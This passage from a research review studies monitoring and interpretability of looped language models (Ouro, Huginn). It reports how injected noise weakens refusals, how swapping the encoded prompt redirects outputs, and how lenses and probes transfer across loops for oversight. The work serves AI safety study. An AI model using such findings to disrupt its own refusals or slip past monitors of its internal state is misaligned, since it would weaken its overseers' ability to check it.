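| 1 | Ouro's answers intact, LoopUS's already affected | not tested |
| 2 | fluent text, unreliable refusals | not tested |
| 4 | broken or unrelated text | little effect on quality or refusals |
| 50 | not tested | little effect on quality or refusals |

At a noise level of 2, the base Ouro-1.4B refused 25% of the safety-test requests, compared with 73% normally. Of the 73 responses that changed from refusals, only 12 complied with the harmful request, while 24 answered a harmless misreading of it and 25 began reasoning but never reached an answer. The two Thinking models refused more often than normal, at 42% and 82%. Across the study, random noise led to harmful compliance in at most 4% of safety answers.

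At noise of 4 and above, the carry models often wrote about mathematics, Python or invented conversations unconnected to the request, which the researchers call prompt amnesia. Huginn's refusal rate stayed at 7% even at the highest noise levels. Huginn lost 14 of its 90 refusals and gained 15 among its 1,260 other answers.

Olszowiec and colleagues conclude that re-read loops are robust to this noise, but in those loops the noise changes a starting state that was already random and leaves the prompt untouched. In a carry loop, the same noise damages the only copy of the prompt.

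Wang and Reid replaced the encoded prompt that Huginn receives at each loop with one from a different question, in some runs only from loop 12 of 16 onwards. The output switched to the new question's answer in all 30 configurations, and the old answer faded from the state within about two loops. Shrinking the encoded prompt to a quarter of its size during just the last four loops destroyed the original prediction on all eight prompts they tried. Huginn is therefore sensitive to interference too, but at the point where the prompt enters each loop. A monitor for such a model would need to check that input as well as the running state.

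### Whether a tool trained at one loop works at another

Monitoring would take less work if researchers could train a tool once and use it at every loop. Wang and Reid's lenses for Huginn come close to allowing this. The map from a layer to the end of loop 8 was almost identical (cosine similarity 0.9991) to the map from the same layer four loops later to the end of loop 12. Misaligning the maps by one loop reduced the similarity to 0.43. In Ouro, aligned maps had an average similarity of 0.885.

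However, the target has to move with the lens. In Huginn, a lens is reliable only within the one or two loops before its target, and in Ouro it fails across the boundary between loops. A fixed target can also make a concept seem to build up over time when the lens is only getting closer to its target. Wang and Reid removed one such apparent rise in Huginn by fitting a lens to the end of every loop.

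Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested directly whether a probe trained on one loop works on another. The probes ranked finished candidate answers by quality, using states from a version of Ouro-2.6B further trained with reinforcement learning. At layer 8, a probe trained and tested on the same loop picked a best answer 40% of the time in the first loop, 56% in the second and 63% in the third, compared with 28% by chance. Kirin then applied the probes to other loops without retraining them.

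| Trained at | Used at | Change in accuracy compared with a probe trained there |
|---|---|---|
| Loop 1 | Loop 4 | 11 to 21 points lower |
| Loop 2 or 3 | Loop 4 | within 2 points |
| Loop 4 | Loop 1 | within 2 points at layers 16 and 24, about 5 lower at layer 8 |

The probe trained on loop 4 did not fail on the first loop, so the first loop probably doesn't use a completely different representation. Kirin suggests that all four loops mostly share one direction, but that the signal in the first is too weak to train a good probe. The first-loop results are uncertain, because probes trained on shuffled labels also scored above chance, for reasons Kirin could not find. In Huginn, a probe trained on the first loop was 9 points less accurate at loop 8 than one trained on loop 8. It seems safer to train a probe on a late loop and check it at each of the others.

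Sparse autoencoders, which describe a state as a combination of a few learned features, are another candidate, and *WriteSAE* (2026) applies them to recurrent state. Wang and Reid described states similarly without training an autoencoder, by approximating each state with a few of the Jacobian lens's token directions. On the question about the boot-shaped country's old currency, the number of places where "Italy" appeared in Ouro rose from 177 to 390 over the loops, while "Euro", a tempting wrong answer, fell from 259 in the second loop to 188. Such a description can leave out most of the state. In Qwen, the chosen directions explained only 4.3% of the variance.

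Kirin also tested a use closer to oversight, predicting whether an answer would be correct from the first 48 tokens of the model's written reasoning. On logic questions where the model had not yet stated an answer, a probe ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one 75.8% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the model's confidence in its tokens. But in a second set of questions, the model's confidence combined with simple facts about each question, such as its length, predicted correctness about as well as the probe did, so the probe may partly have been detecting how hard the questions were. Between two attempts at the same question in that set, the probe still ranked the correct one higher 74% of the time, but a separate language model fine-tuned on the visible text did about as well. In this test, the internal states gave little information that could not also be found in the text.
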